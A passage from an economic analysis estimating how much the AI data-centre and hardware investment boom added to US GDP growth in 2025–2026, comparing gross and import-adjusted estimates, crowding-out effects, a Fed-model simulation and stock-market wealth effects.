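- At the old rate of 9%, it would have contributed about 0.22.
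- The new part is the difference, 0.12 of a point.

About two-thirds of software's contribution in 2025 was therefore a continuation of its earlier trend. Business spending on computers, by contrast, grew by about 6% a year in dollars between mid-2017 and mid-2023, then by about 40% a year over the next three years. Growth at the earlier rate would account for little of the increase in those three years.

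The same correction can be applied roughly to Carson Group's whole 0.8 of a point for 2025. Subtracting software leaves about 0.46 for equipment, which was around 1.7% of GDP. If equipment had kept growing at 6%, it would have contributed 0.1, so about 0.36 is new. Adding software's 0.12 gives just under half a point, or a little over a fifth of the year's growth. This is an approximation because it applies the growth rate of spending on computers, in dollars, to a wider category measured after inflation, and because the old growth rates might not have continued.

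A broader measure gives a similar figure. EconoTimes, citing a Federal Reserve note, reports that investment in equipment and intellectual property rose by 0.8 percentage points as a share of GDP between 2024 and the first quarter of 2026. That is also about half a point a year, over a bit more than a year and a half. The measure includes equipment unrelated to AI, such as trucks and aircraft, so weak investment there could be hiding some of the increase in computers.

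Panday and Gruenwald, writing for the ratings and data company S&P Global, produced a very large number and a small one from much the same spending categories by using different baselines. They counted data-centre and power construction, information processing equipment, software and research. In the first half of 2025, data centres and related high-tech spending supplied 80% of the growth in private domestic demand, which excludes trade, inventories and government. But they estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was only about half a percentage point larger than it would have been if spending in these categories had kept to its 2011–2022 trend.

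That half point is the effect on the level of GDP that had built up since the end of 2022, an average of 0.2 points a year over two and a half years. The effect is much smaller than the 80% figure suggests because software and research were already growing quickly in the years that set the trend, and because the first half of 2025 was unusually strong for equipment. The paper does not explain how this estimate treats imports, although it notes that a large and growing proportion of the hardware comes from abroad.

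In 2025, equipment was a bit less than 60% of the gross contribution by Carson Group's measure, but about three-quarters of what remains after removing ordinary growth. The boom's addition to growth is therefore mostly servers and chips, the items that American companies are most likely to import.

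## After subtracting imports

The research firm Capital Economics points out that imports now supply nearly all computer hardware, unlike during the dot-com boom. Much of the gross contribution was therefore not American production, and a *net* contribution subtracts that part. Net estimates are much lower than the headline figures, but they still range from about zero to more than a third of growth.

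### One data centre in the accounts

The table shows how much subtracting imports can remove from the $8.2 billion cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus. It applies two of Furman's import shares, about 90% for computers and 10% for construction.

| $ billion | Cost | Imports | US production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 5.60 | 5.04 | 0.56 |
| Data-centre facility | 2.20 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
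| Power infrastructure | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Total | 8.20 | 5.30 | 2.90 |

The campus adds $8.2 billion to investment and $5.3 billion to imports, so GDP rises by $2.9 billion, or 35% of the cost. Equipment accounts for two-thirds of the cost but only a fifth of the $2.9 billion produced in the United States.

The true figure may be lower, because a data centre contains far more machinery than an ordinary building. In a cost breakdown by Carpinelli and colleagues, electrical systems and cooling make up about 60% of everything apart from the server racks, and some of that machinery is also imported. If imports supplied half of it instead of a tenth, American production would fall to about $2.3 billion, or 28% of the cost.

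In a $33 trillion economy, a tenth of a percentage point of growth is $33 billion. To add that much after subtracting imports, companies would have to build eleven more of these campuses than they built the year before, compared with four more before subtracting imports.

The order of the work also affects growth. Suppose a company puts up the buildings and power supply in the first year, installs the equipment in the second, and builds nothing in the third:

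| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 2.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Imports | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Added to GDP | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Change in investment from the year before | +2.6 | +3.0 | −5.6 |
| Change in GDP from the year before | +2.3 | −1.8 | −0.6 |

Investment rises by $3 billion in the second year, so the gross contribution is positive, but the net contribution is negative because imported racks replace domestic building work. The table leaves out the services the data centre sells once it is running. Nationally, much of this effect averages out because campuses are at different stages. But if many new buildings are ready for equipment at the same time, the gross contribution can rise while the net contribution falls.

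### Estimates for 2025

Carpinelli and colleagues subtract imports of technology hardware from the two categories in Furman's 92% figure, information processing equipment and software. This cuts the categories' contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from over one percentage point to about 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average at around 20% of growth, but their rounded figures give about 15% (0.37 points out of 2.5). Either share is large for categories that make up about 4% of GDP.

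The same paper also estimates the contribution from the production side, by adding up the growth in value added in three American industries: computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and other information services, and computer systems design. This method doesn't require matching imports to investment, because a server built in Mexico isn't counted in an American industry's value added. The three industries contributed 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of growth in that half-year. This is higher than the net investment figure partly because it includes services that data centres sell. It also includes a good deal of work unrelated to AI, since computer systems design, which supplied more than half of the second-quarter figure, covers all kinds of IT projects.

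Other forecasters reached similar net figures for the first half of 2025. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) estimated that AI capital spending minus technology imports added about 0.3 points to annualised growth. The consultancy EY put the net contribution of generative AI at 0.4 points, after allowing for trade in computers and intellectual property. Carpinelli and colleagues' estimates average 0.45 points over those two quarters. They also report that the research firm Evercore ISI got results close to theirs after subtracting imports, but put AI's share of growth at 70% before subtracting them. Furman's two categories contributed about 1.5 points over the same six months, so imports explain most of the difference between the headlines and these estimates.

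The lowest well-known figure for all of 2025 comes from Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, who said in an interview for the Atlantic Council's *AI, supply chains, and trade resets* (2026) that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth. Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports that the main reason Hatzius gave was that much of the spending "adds to Taiwanese GDP, and it adds to Korean GDP". Imports explain why the hardware adds little to US GDP, but they don't explain a total of zero, because the buildings and software are mostly American.

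"Basically zero" probably means a small positive number. *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an earlier calculation by Hatzius's team that AI had added $45 billion to officially measured GDP since 2022, or about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. American firms' annual spending on AI infrastructure had risen by $400 billion over that time, so about 11% of the increase was counted in measured GDP.

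Joseph Politano, an economic analyst, calculates that AI investment supplied 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2% growth in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025*. A rough check gives the same answer. After removing ordinary growth, equipment contributed about 0.36 points and software about 0.12. If only 10–20% of the equipment was made in the US, its net contribution was about 0.05 points. Adding software and about 0.04 points for data-centre construction gives a total of about 0.2, or about a tenth of the year's growth.

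### The Federal Reserve formula

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve publish their method in full, so anyone can recalculate the estimate as new data arrive. They add up the contributions of computers, software, data centres and power facilities, then adjust for trade in computers. With its symbols simplified, the formula for each category is:

Contribution = s₀ × 4g + s₁ × (G − 4q)

- s₀ is the category's share of GDP in the previous quarter, and s₁ is its share in the current one, both in current dollars.
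- g is the category's growth during the quarter, in per cent after inflation.
- q is real GDP growth during the quarter.
- G is the annualised rate of GDP growth, which is q compounded over four quarters.

The first term does nearly all the work. It is the calculation that gave the rough contributions for the third quarter of 2026.

The second term corrects for compounding. If GDP grows by 0.5% in a quarter, multiplying by four gives 2.0%, but four such quarters would give 2.015%. The formula divides the missing 0.015 of a point among the categories according to their size. Computers, at about 1.2% of GDP, get about 0.0002 of a point, too little to affect any published figure.

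For trade, the authors apply the formula to exports and imports of computers, peripherals and parts, and imports enter with a minus sign. But some imported computers are laptops for households, which are part of consumption, and subtracting them from investment would remove something that investment never included. The authors therefore multiply the s₀ of imports by a weight:

w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

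Capital goods here are all imported machinery and equipment except vehicles, and consumer goods are all imported consumer products except food and vehicles. If the country imported $60 of capital goods for every $40 of consumer goods, w would be 0.6, and the formula would count only 60% of computer imports. Exports have a separate weight, calculated in the same way.

The weight w addresses a real problem, but crudely. It depends on the country's imports of aircraft, clothes and toys, and does not directly measure who buys the computers. During a server boom, businesses probably buy a larger share of imported computers than w implies, so the formula probably subtracts too little.

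Axios reports a net contribution of 0.73 points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports (imports minus exports). The gross contribution was therefore about 1.18 points, and the net contribution was 35% of growth. If w was around 0.6, counting all the trade in computers would have subtracted roughly 0.75 points instead of 0.45, lowering the net contribution by about 0.3 points, to about 0.43.

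Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) cites lower figures from the same Federal Reserve work, with a net contribution of 0.63 percentage points to 1.6% growth. Revisions to the official data probably explain the difference. The net contribution also varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and was only 0.14 points at the end of 2025.

### Estimates for 2026

Knightley's preferred estimate, for the year to the second quarter of 2026, includes investment in computers, software and data centres, minus net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. Subtracting those imports lowers the share of GDP growth from 44% to 36%, close to the net average of 37% over the previous four quarters. Knightley suspects that the estimate still includes some spending unrelated to AI, and rounds it down to about a third. GDP grew by a little over 2%, so 36% of that growth is about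 0.8 percentage points.

Economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) reaches a very different result for the third quarter. It compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. BEA's second release revised both upward, and their contributions to growth roughly cancelled out, as in most of the earlier quarters Chinn had examined.

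The comparison leaves out data-centre and power construction, which is mostly domestic, but this category is too small to make much difference to growth. A larger problem is that the import data include many products that did not become business investment in computers in the third quarter. Software alone contributed about 0.46 points that quarter, so if the total was near zero, computers minus imports must have contributed about −0.46. Buying an imported server leaves GDP unchanged, so that figure would not be negative if the data covered only imported computers that businesses bought that quarter. Zero is therefore better read as a lower limit than as the most likely value.

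### Why the net estimates disagree

*Matching imports to AI.* Trade statistics don't separate AI chips from other chips, so researchers have to choose which imports to subtract. Epoch AI tracks graphics processors through just two customs codes, 8471.50 and 8473.30. The Federal Reserve formula covers all computers, peripherals and parts, while Knightley and Chinn add semiconductors. The broadest measure, by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, also includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. On that measure, AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Only about half of those AI-related imports were computer hardware.

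Subtracting a broader category of imports lowers the net contribution unless the investment category is broadened to match. Knightley puts technology imports at $60 billion a month, or $720 billion a year, while businesses were investing $406 billion a year in computers. Many of the imported chips must have gone into cars, phones and other products. Leaving out semiconductors overstates the contribution, because some companies assemble servers in the United States from foreign chips, and the estimate then counts those chips as American-made.

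Including software raises the net contribution because most of it is produced domestically. But about two-thirds of software's contribution in 2025 continued its earlier trend, so a net estimate that excludes foreign hardware can still overstate the effect of AI. At its old rate, software would have contributed 0.22 points in 2025. If the same amount is subtracted from the Federal Reserve figure of 0.73 points for early 2026, about half a point of growth beyond that trend remains.

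An import enters the accounts when it crosses the border, which may be months before a company installs it. Suppose a $4 million rack arrives in March and goes into a data centre in May. In the first quarter, imports and inventories both rise by $4 million. In the second, inventories fall by $4 million and investment rises by the same amount. GDP is unchanged in both quarters. An analyst who subtracts imports from investment and ignores inventories would conclude that AI lowered GDP by $4 million in the first quarter and raised it by $4 million in the second.

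The rush to import before the new tariffs made this worse in early 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues report that computer imports grew at an annualised rate of 236% in the first quarter and investment in computers at 104%, equivalent to rises of about 35% and 20% within the quarter. The net contribution was therefore probably too low while companies built up stockpiles and too high while they used them up.

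*The AI Boom Is Being Fueled by Imports—and Free Trade* (Lincicome, Carrillo Obregon and Smitson, 2026) reports that AI hardware has since entered almost free of tariffs, so companies have had less reason to stockpile it. But hardware is still installed some time after it arrives. Inventories and government purchases contributed 2.6 percentage points to growth in the third quarter of 2026, and some of that may have been imported hardware not yet installed in a data centre. This could explain part of Chinn's result. Comparisons over a full year, like Knightley's, are less affected by the delay.

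According to Knightley's figures, US exports of technology products rose from $9 billion to $17 billion a month over two years. Annual exports therefore grew by about $48 billion each year, or 0.15% of GDP. Knightley and the Federal Reserve economists count exports, but Chinn's comparison uses only imports.

Some exports contain imported parts that pass through the country without becoming American investment, and those parts shouldn't be subtracted from the buildout's contribution. Other exports are American-made chips and machines for data centres abroad. These belong in an estimate of AI's contribution to the economy, but not in an estimate of the American buildout's contribution. The distinction matters because a restriction that applied only to training in the United States would not directly stop foreign companies from buying American hardware.

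*Prices.* Statisticians may use different price indexes for investment and imports, which matters now that memory chips, as Carollo and colleagues found, have become more expensive. Suppose a company imports 100 servers one year and 110 the next, at prices 15% higher, so it spends 26.5% more. If the price index for investment rose by 5%, real investment appears to grow by about 20%. If the index for imports rose by 20%, real imports appear to grow by only about 5%. The servers then appear to make a positive net contribution to GDP growth, even though both figures measure the same imported servers.

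This may affect Knightley's estimate, which adjusts imports for inflation using an index of US producer prices for electronic components. If memory prices have risen faster than prices for complete servers, that index would understate import growth. Knightley's subtraction for imports is certainly small, lowering AI investment's share of growth by only eight percentage points, or less than 0.2 points of growth itself. In dollars, though, the trade deficit in these products roughly doubled in two years to more than $40 billion a month, an increase equal to nearly 0.4% of GDP each year. Knightley's 36% is therefore probably too high, and Chinn's zero is probably too low.

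### Subtracting imports from AI alone

One objection to all these net estimates is that they subtract imports only from AI investment, which seems to make AI's contribution look unfairly small. When statisticians calculate GDP, they subtract total imports without assigning them to particular kinds of spending, and consumers also buy foreign cars, clothes and phones.

Suppose that consumer spending rises by $100, including $20 of imports, and AI investment rises by $50, including $40 of imports:

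| $ | No imports assigned | AI imports assigned | All imports assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| AI investment | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Imports not assigned to a category | −60 | −20 | 0 |
| GDP | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The objection is right about comparisons between categories. Carpinelli and colleagues compare their net figures for technology with contributions of 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points from consumer spending, which still include imported goods. This exaggerates consumer spending's lead. A fair ranking would use the last column.

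But the contribution of AI investment is $10 in both of the last two columns, because assigning the consumers' imports changes only the figure for consumers. The objection is therefore a reason to subtract imports from every category. It doesn't support using the $50, because $40 of that paid for production in other countries.

### American income from foreign-made chips

A better reason to think the net estimates are too low is that they may miss some of the income earned by US companies that design the hardware. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make them, and other companies assemble many of the servers in Mexico and elsewhere. The price of an imported server therefore includes income for American engineers and shareholders. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may understate this income if they don't fully record it as exports of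 services.

Suppose a $4 million rack contains $2 million of foreign manufacturing and $2 million of income for its American designer. The division is hypothetical, but the entries show the problem:

- Investment rises by $4 million, and imports of goods subtract $4 million.
- If statisticians record the design income as a service export, it adds $2 million, and GDP correctly rises by $2 million.
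- If they miss the export, GDP doesn't change, and the accounts understate American production.

Most net estimates could miss this income even when the official accounts include it, because they subtract imported hardware, while the payment for the design is recorded under trade in services. EY's estimate does allow for trade in intellectual property, and at 0.4 points for early 2025 it is close to the other net estimates for that period. The income also adds to US GDP only if it arises in the United States. If a designer books it through a foreign subsidiary, it can add to American shareholders' income but not to US GDP.

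Goldman's "true GDP" figure gives some idea of how large such omissions could be. Its economists subtracted price increases, foreign sales of equipment made abroad, and imported inputs from company revenues. This gave $160 billion since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, compared with 0.1 in the official data. Lichtenberg attributes the gap to chips counting as intermediate inputs until someone sells a final product, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a server is already a final product when a cloud company buys it as an investment. Since the calculation begins with revenue, it probably also captures some of the American income from chips made abroad. Even this higher figure is far below the one percentage point or more in most gross estimates.

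### Gross and net estimates compared

The table is ordered roughly by the period covered. Contributions for single quarters and half-years are annualised, and shares are of GDP growth unless otherwise noted. "Processing equipment" means information processing equipment.

| Author | Date | Period | Categories | Imports subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, in Lichtenberg | Sept 2025 | 2022 to mid-2025 | Equipment, structures, software, research | Yes | 0.1 point a year |
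| Furman, in Lichtenberg | Sept 2025 | First half 2025 | Processing equipment, software | No | About 1.5 points, 92% |
| S&P Global | 2025 | First half 2025 | Processing equipment, software, research, data-centre and power construction | No | 80% of growth in private domestic demand |
| Evercore ISI, in Carpinelli and colleagues | Oct 2025 | First half 2025 | AI-driven investment | No | 70% |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | Oct 2025 | First half 2025 | AI capital spending | Yes | 0.3 point |
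| EY | 2025 | First half 2025 | Generative AI investment | Yes, with trade in intellectual property | 0.4 point |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Jan 2026 | Q1, Q2, Q3 2025 | Processing equipment, software | Yes | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 point |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Jan 2026 | Q1, Q2 2025 | Value added in three technology industries | Not needed | 0.5, 0.7 point; about 40% |
| Rubinton and Patro | Feb 2026 | Data to Q3 2025 | Processing equipment, software, research, data-centre construction | No | 39% |
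| Carson Group | 2026 | 2025 | Processing equipment, software | No | 0.8 point, 36% |
| Hatzius, for the Atlantic Council | Jan 2026 | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Politano, in Tom's Hardware | 2026 | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | 0.2 point, 9% |
| Soto and colleagues | July 2026 | Q4 2025 | Computers, software, data centres, power facilities | Both ways | Gross 0.75, net 0.14 point |
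| Soto and colleagues | July 2026 | Q1 2026 | Computers, software, data centres, power facilities | Both ways | Gross 1.18, net 0.73 point (35%) |
| Official figures, in Bove | May 2026 | Q1 2026 | Processing equipment, software, research | No | 1.52 points, 76% |
| Knightley | 2026 | Year to Q2 2026 | Processing equipment, software, data-centre construction | No | 50% |
| Knightley | 2026 | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers, software | No | 44% |
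| Knightley | 2026 | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Yes | 36% |
| Econbrowser | Aug 2026 | Quarters to Q2 2026 | Processing equipment, software | Yes | About zero, except in Q2 2026 |
| Rough calculation from BEA data | Nov 2026 | Q3 2026 | Processing equipment, software | No | 1.2 points, 28% |
| Econbrowser | Nov 2026 | Q3 2026 | Computers, software | Yes | About zero |
| Slok | Nov 2026 | "Recent" | AI-related investment | Unclear | 1.3 points |

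## What growth would have been without the boom

A net contribution excludes foreign production, but it still counts all the American work on the buildout as additional, as if those workers would otherwise have produced nothing. The 200-megawatt campus, for example, contains $2.9 billion of American production. If half of its electricians, engineers and materials would otherwise have gone into apartments or factories of equal value, the campus raised GDP by only $1.45 billion. Economists call this displacement *crowding out*.

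How much a project displaces depends on how much slack the economy has. In a deep recession, many of those electricians would have been unemployed, and nearly all of the $2.9 billion would be new output. But as Furman points out, the buildout came when the Federal Reserve already considered the economy to be at full employment and inflation was above its target. In those conditions, extra demand mostly draws workers away from other jobs or pushes up prices, and the Fed responds by keeping interest rates higher than it otherwise would. Without the boom, rates would have been lower, and homebuyers and other companies would have spent more.

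When Furman gave the 0.1% figure in 2025, he also made a rough allowance for this. He said that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have brought enough growth in other sectors to "make up about half of what we got from the AI boom", according to Fortune (2025). The economy would then have grown at an annualised rate of about 0.85% in the first half of 2025, instead of 1.6%. His guess probably still attributes too much of the growth to AI, because the contribution he halved included imported equipment.

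### What the buildout displaced

Interest rates spread the effect to businesses unrelated to AI. Ma (2025), in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*, reports Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro's argument that investors reward technology companies for announcing more spending, so the companies invest more and their share prices climb further. Higher share prices make it easier for people and companies to spend, he argues, and the Fed may have to set a higher interest rate to compensate. The technology companies have also begun to compete directly with other borrowers. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by the New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu, puts the new debt they raised in late 2025 at over $100 billion.

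If AI investment pushes up interest rates, housing should suffer first, because most buyers borrow. The market for new homes cooled substantially in 2025, as Ma reports, and builders cut back. But the high mortgage rates that caused this began in 2022, when the Fed was fighting post-pandemic inflation and the AI buildout was still too small to affect rates. AI didn't cause that rise, though it may have slowed the fall in mortgage rates since then.

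Business investment shows a clearer shift. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over roughly the same period, spending on those three categories rose above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. If the buildout caused all of the 0.7-point decline in other investment, it displaced more than half as much investment as it added.

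Trade figures are consistent with some displacement. The trade deficit in AI equipment has surged, but the rest of the deficit has shrunk, leaving the overall balance roughly unchanged. A country that invests more without running a larger deficit has to save more or invest less in other things. But this doesn't establish which change came first. Bivens attributes the weakness of other investment to uncertainty about tariffs, the scale of deportations, threats to the Fed's independence, and a 2025 budget law that put upward pressure on interest rates. Any of these could have reduced investment without AI.

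Construction outside data centres has fallen sharply. After adjusting for building costs, Furman reports these changes over the year to late 2026:

| Type of construction | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| All nonresidential, except data centres and power | −13% |
| Factories | −22% |
| Offices | −13% |
| Warehouses | −13% |
| Power, including oil and gas | +6% |

Data centres and factories need many of the same electricians, so competition for workers could account for some of the decline, but probably not most of it. Data-centre construction was only about $30 billion a year in late 2025, which is little compared with the rest of the industry. Factory building was also coming down from a surge that followed the 2022 subsidies for chip plants, and demand for offices has been weak since many people began working from home.

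*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds that data centres bring lasting gains in local employment and in the number of businesses, along with higher house prices. But local gains can exceed the national gain, because an electrician who moves to Virginia to wire a data centre leaves a vacancy somewhere else.

The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. Dutta warned in August 2025 that bills were rising substantially in parts of the Midwest and Southeast, leaving households less to spend on other things. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a study in which data centres caused average US retail rates to "fall modestly" between 2015 and 2024, because large, steady customers help pay a grid's fixed costs. Both could be right, since the national average can fall while rates rise in some regions.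 The study also ends before most of the buildout, and Alvarez and colleagues find that electricity prices rise only some time after a data centre arrives. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, estimate that data centres could add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual consumer price inflation in 2030. The Fed's inflation target is 2%, so even the upper estimate would call for only a small change in interest rates.

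Chip prices have moved more, and Lenzu finds that the higher cost of memory is now reaching buyers of consumer electronics. If a household puts off buying a laptop because of the higher price, that purchase has clearly been crowded out, but this has little effect on US GDP because the laptop would probably have been imported too. The household and the foreign manufacturer bear the loss.

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of AI, because tariffs, interest rates and the after-effects of the pandemic were changing at the same time. A model can hold those other influences constant, but its results then depend on its equations.

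### Furman's simulation

In November 2026 Furman replaced the guess with a simulation in FRB/US, the model that Fed staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. The model has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data. Furman used it to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

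The difference in spending starts in mid-2024 and reaches 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. It covers computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction. Furman assumes that imports supply 75% of it, including close to 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and about 10% of the construction. That leaves American production equal to about 0.3% of GDP.

The model then works out how everyone else responds. Workers and suppliers spend part of what they earn from the buildout, which creates more demand. Stronger demand also leads the Fed to raise interest rates, which reduces housing and other investment. The simulated Fed follows an *inertial* rule, meaning that it changes rates gradually. A common version of such a rule is:

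Interest rate = 0.85 × last quarter's rate + 0.15 × target rate

The target rate goes up when inflation rises or when the economy produces more than it can sustain. With these weights, the Fed makes 15% of the required change in the first quarter and nearly half of it within a year. Crowding out therefore builds slowly and has not reached its full effect two years into a boom.

Expectations in the simulation also adjust slowly because people form them from patterns in past data. People don't spend more today on the chance that AI will make them richer in 2030, which makes the boom's effect on demand smaller. Bond investors don't push up long-term rates in anticipation either, which makes the effect larger.

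By the third quarter of 2026, the buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. Furman also ran two paths to the end of 2028. In one, above-trend spending levels off at the 1.6% of GDP it is on course to reach by the end of 2026. In the other, it keeps rising by another half a per cent of GDP each year, which would take it to 2.6%. The third column below applies the 75% import share:

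| Date and path | Above-trend spending, % of GDP | American-made part, % of GDP | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 | 1.3 | 0.33 | +0.3% | −0.1 point |
| End of 2028, spending levels off | 1.6 | 0.40 | +0.45% | −0.25 point |
| End of 2028, spending keeps rising | 2.6 | 0.65 | +0.7% | −0.35 point |

In all three rows, the effect on GDP is close to the value of the American-made part. The extra spending by workers and suppliers roughly cancels the crowding out through interest rates, so the import share matters most. Furman notes that, based on the trade data, this share could be even higher than 75%. At 85%, the American-made part in the third quarter of 2026 would be about 0.2% of GDP, and the total effect would probably shrink to about that size.

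The effect on growth is small. An increase of 0.3% over nine quarters is about 0.13 percentage points a year, or about 6% of the growth in that period. The buildout adds about 0.07 points a year from then until the end of 2028 if spending levels off, and less than 0.2 even if spending keeps rising. These numbers are lower than most net contributions because the simulation excludes software and the growth that would have come from the earlier trend.

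Two of the assumptions could change the result. One is the policy rule. The Fed may decide that AI is raising the economy's capacity and keep rates below what the rule prescribes. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends roughly this. It points to the late 1990s, when Fed chairman Alan Greenspan believed productivity was growing faster and largely resisted further rate increases, and inflation stayed low. With lower rates, the buildout would displace less and raise GDP more, at the risk of higher inflation. Lenzu warns that an overheating economy and one with growing capacity can look identical in the data for years.

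The simulation also leaves out productivity gains, both from using AI and from the new equipment. Furman thinks a small gain has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects so far, and suggest that the recent pickup in productivity had causes that predate generative AI. The omission probably matters little for 2026, but it makes the simulation a poor guide to an economy after a decade without AI.

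### How share prices add to spending

Adding the stock market roughly doubles the effect. With both the buildout and the share gains that came with it, Furman's simulation puts GDP about 0.6% higher and the unemployment rate about 0.3 percentage points lower. The extra 0.3% of GDP comes from a *wealth effect*, which works in four steps:

1. Investors expect AI to raise profits, and share prices go up.
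2. Households that own shares, directly or through pension funds, become wealthier.
3. These households spend a few cents more each year for every dollar they have gained.
4. Some of the extra spending goes on imports, and the rest raises GDP until higher interest rates offset part of it.

Bigot and Espic (2026) explain the third step in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a note from the French central bank. Shareholders feel they have more to live on in the long run, so they save less for emergencies. They can also borrow more easily, because lenders see them as safer. If share prices stayed where they were, households would keep spending at the higher level, but their consumption would soon stop growing faster than their income.

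Seven companies at the centre of the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. So a large part of the increase in household wealth came from companies outside that group, and some of it would have happened without AI.

Bigot and Espic's estimate is much larger than Furman's. They model quarterly consumption growth using changes in income, government transfers, household credit, unemployment and the S&P 500 share index. Their equation also includes a gradual return to the long-run relationship between consumption, income and wealth whenever consumption moves away from it. In that relationship, they separate the wealth of the 20% of households with the highest incomes from everyone else's, because rich households spend a smaller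 fraction of each extra dollar. They fitted the equation to data from 1990 to 2019 and used it to break down later growth, attributing around half of the 2.1% growth in consumption in 2025 to rising household wealth.

Half of the 2.1% growth in consumption is about one percentage point. Consumption is 68% of GDP, so wealth contributed roughly 0.7 points to GDP growth in a single year. Furman's extra 0.3% is an effect on the level of GDP that built up over several years.

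Much of the gap comes from what each estimate counts as wealth. Bigot and Espic include all household wealth, whatever made it grow, while Furman counts only the gains linked to AI. If two-fifths of the 0.7 percentage points came from the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large technology companies, their share would be about 0.3 points. Pantheon Macroeconomics reached the same figure another way. It estimated that households gained $3.8 trillion in 2025 from their holdings of these companies, and that this raised consumption by 0.4 percentage points and GDP growth by 0.3 (Fortune, 2026).

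This still leaves 0.3 percentage points in one year, compared with Furman's 0.3% over the whole boom. Part of the remaining difference is that FRB/US accounts for higher interest rates and imported consumer goods. Bigot and Espic's equation does not include interest rates and was not designed to trace the extra spending through to GDP. It also assumes that households in 2025 responded to wealth as they did before 2020, an assumption Furman has since questioned.

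Economists' estimates of how much households spend from each dollar of stock-market gains range from about 1 cent to 4 cents. Furman thinks the figure has been only about 1 cent since the pandemic, according to Baker's *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026). Furman argues that if people had been spending their gains at the old rate, consumption would be an especially high share of GDP, and it isn't. Bivens uses 2 cents. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve note by Beach, Gamber and Moran in which the figure fell from 3.4 cents in 2000 to 2.6 in 2019, as wealth became more concentrated. Baker, an economist who has long warned of an AI bubble, uses the conventional 3 cents, and Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) uses 4.

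The next table applies each rate to a $10 trillion change in share wealth, in a $33 trillion economy and before subtracting imports:

| Estimate | Cents per dollar | Change in annual consumption | As a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Baker | 1 | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| Bivens | 2 | $200 billion | 0.6% |
| Beach, Gamber and Moran, in Econbrowser | 2.6 | $260 billion | 0.8% |
| Baker | 3 | $300 billion | 0.9% |
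| Oxford Economics | 4 | $400 billion | 1.2% |

Baker has a possible answer to Furman's point about the consumption share. The national accounts treat buying a home as investment and count what the home would rent for as the owner's spending on housing. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying has risen about 20% more than rents. If owners think of that extra cost as spending, they are consuming about $530 billion a year (1.6% of GDP) more than the accounts show, and the old wealth effect may still hold. Baker calls this speculative, and it is hard to test. But Furman's inference is also indirect, because tariffs and high borrowing costs could have held consumption down while wealth pushed it up. A wealth effect of 2 to 3 cents per dollar seems more likely than 1 cent.

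### The claim that AI prevented a recession

Van Nieuwerburgh, whose projection of the buildout reached $10.3 trillion, takes the opposite view from Furman. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School. In support, the school's article states that AI-related infrastructure investment was driving nearly all US growth by late 2025. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, gives a similar warning in *The next recession*, an event announcement that describes the economy as running on "just one engine".

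The claim is strongest for the fourth quarter of 2025, when GDP grew at an annualised rate of only 0.2%. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending made a gross contribution of 0.75 points that quarter, and without it GDP would have shrunk by about 0.5%. Subtracting their net estimate of 0.14 points instead leaves growth slightly above zero. As Bivens notes, a federal government shutdown slowed the economy that quarter, and its effects were temporary.

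A recession is a broad decline that lasts for months, so one weak quarter would not qualify. In the first quarter of 2026, subtracting the boom's gross contribution leaves growth of 0.9%. In the third quarter, subtracting information processing equipment and software leaves about 3.1%. Gross contributions overstate how much American output depends on the boom, so these are the strictest tests available.

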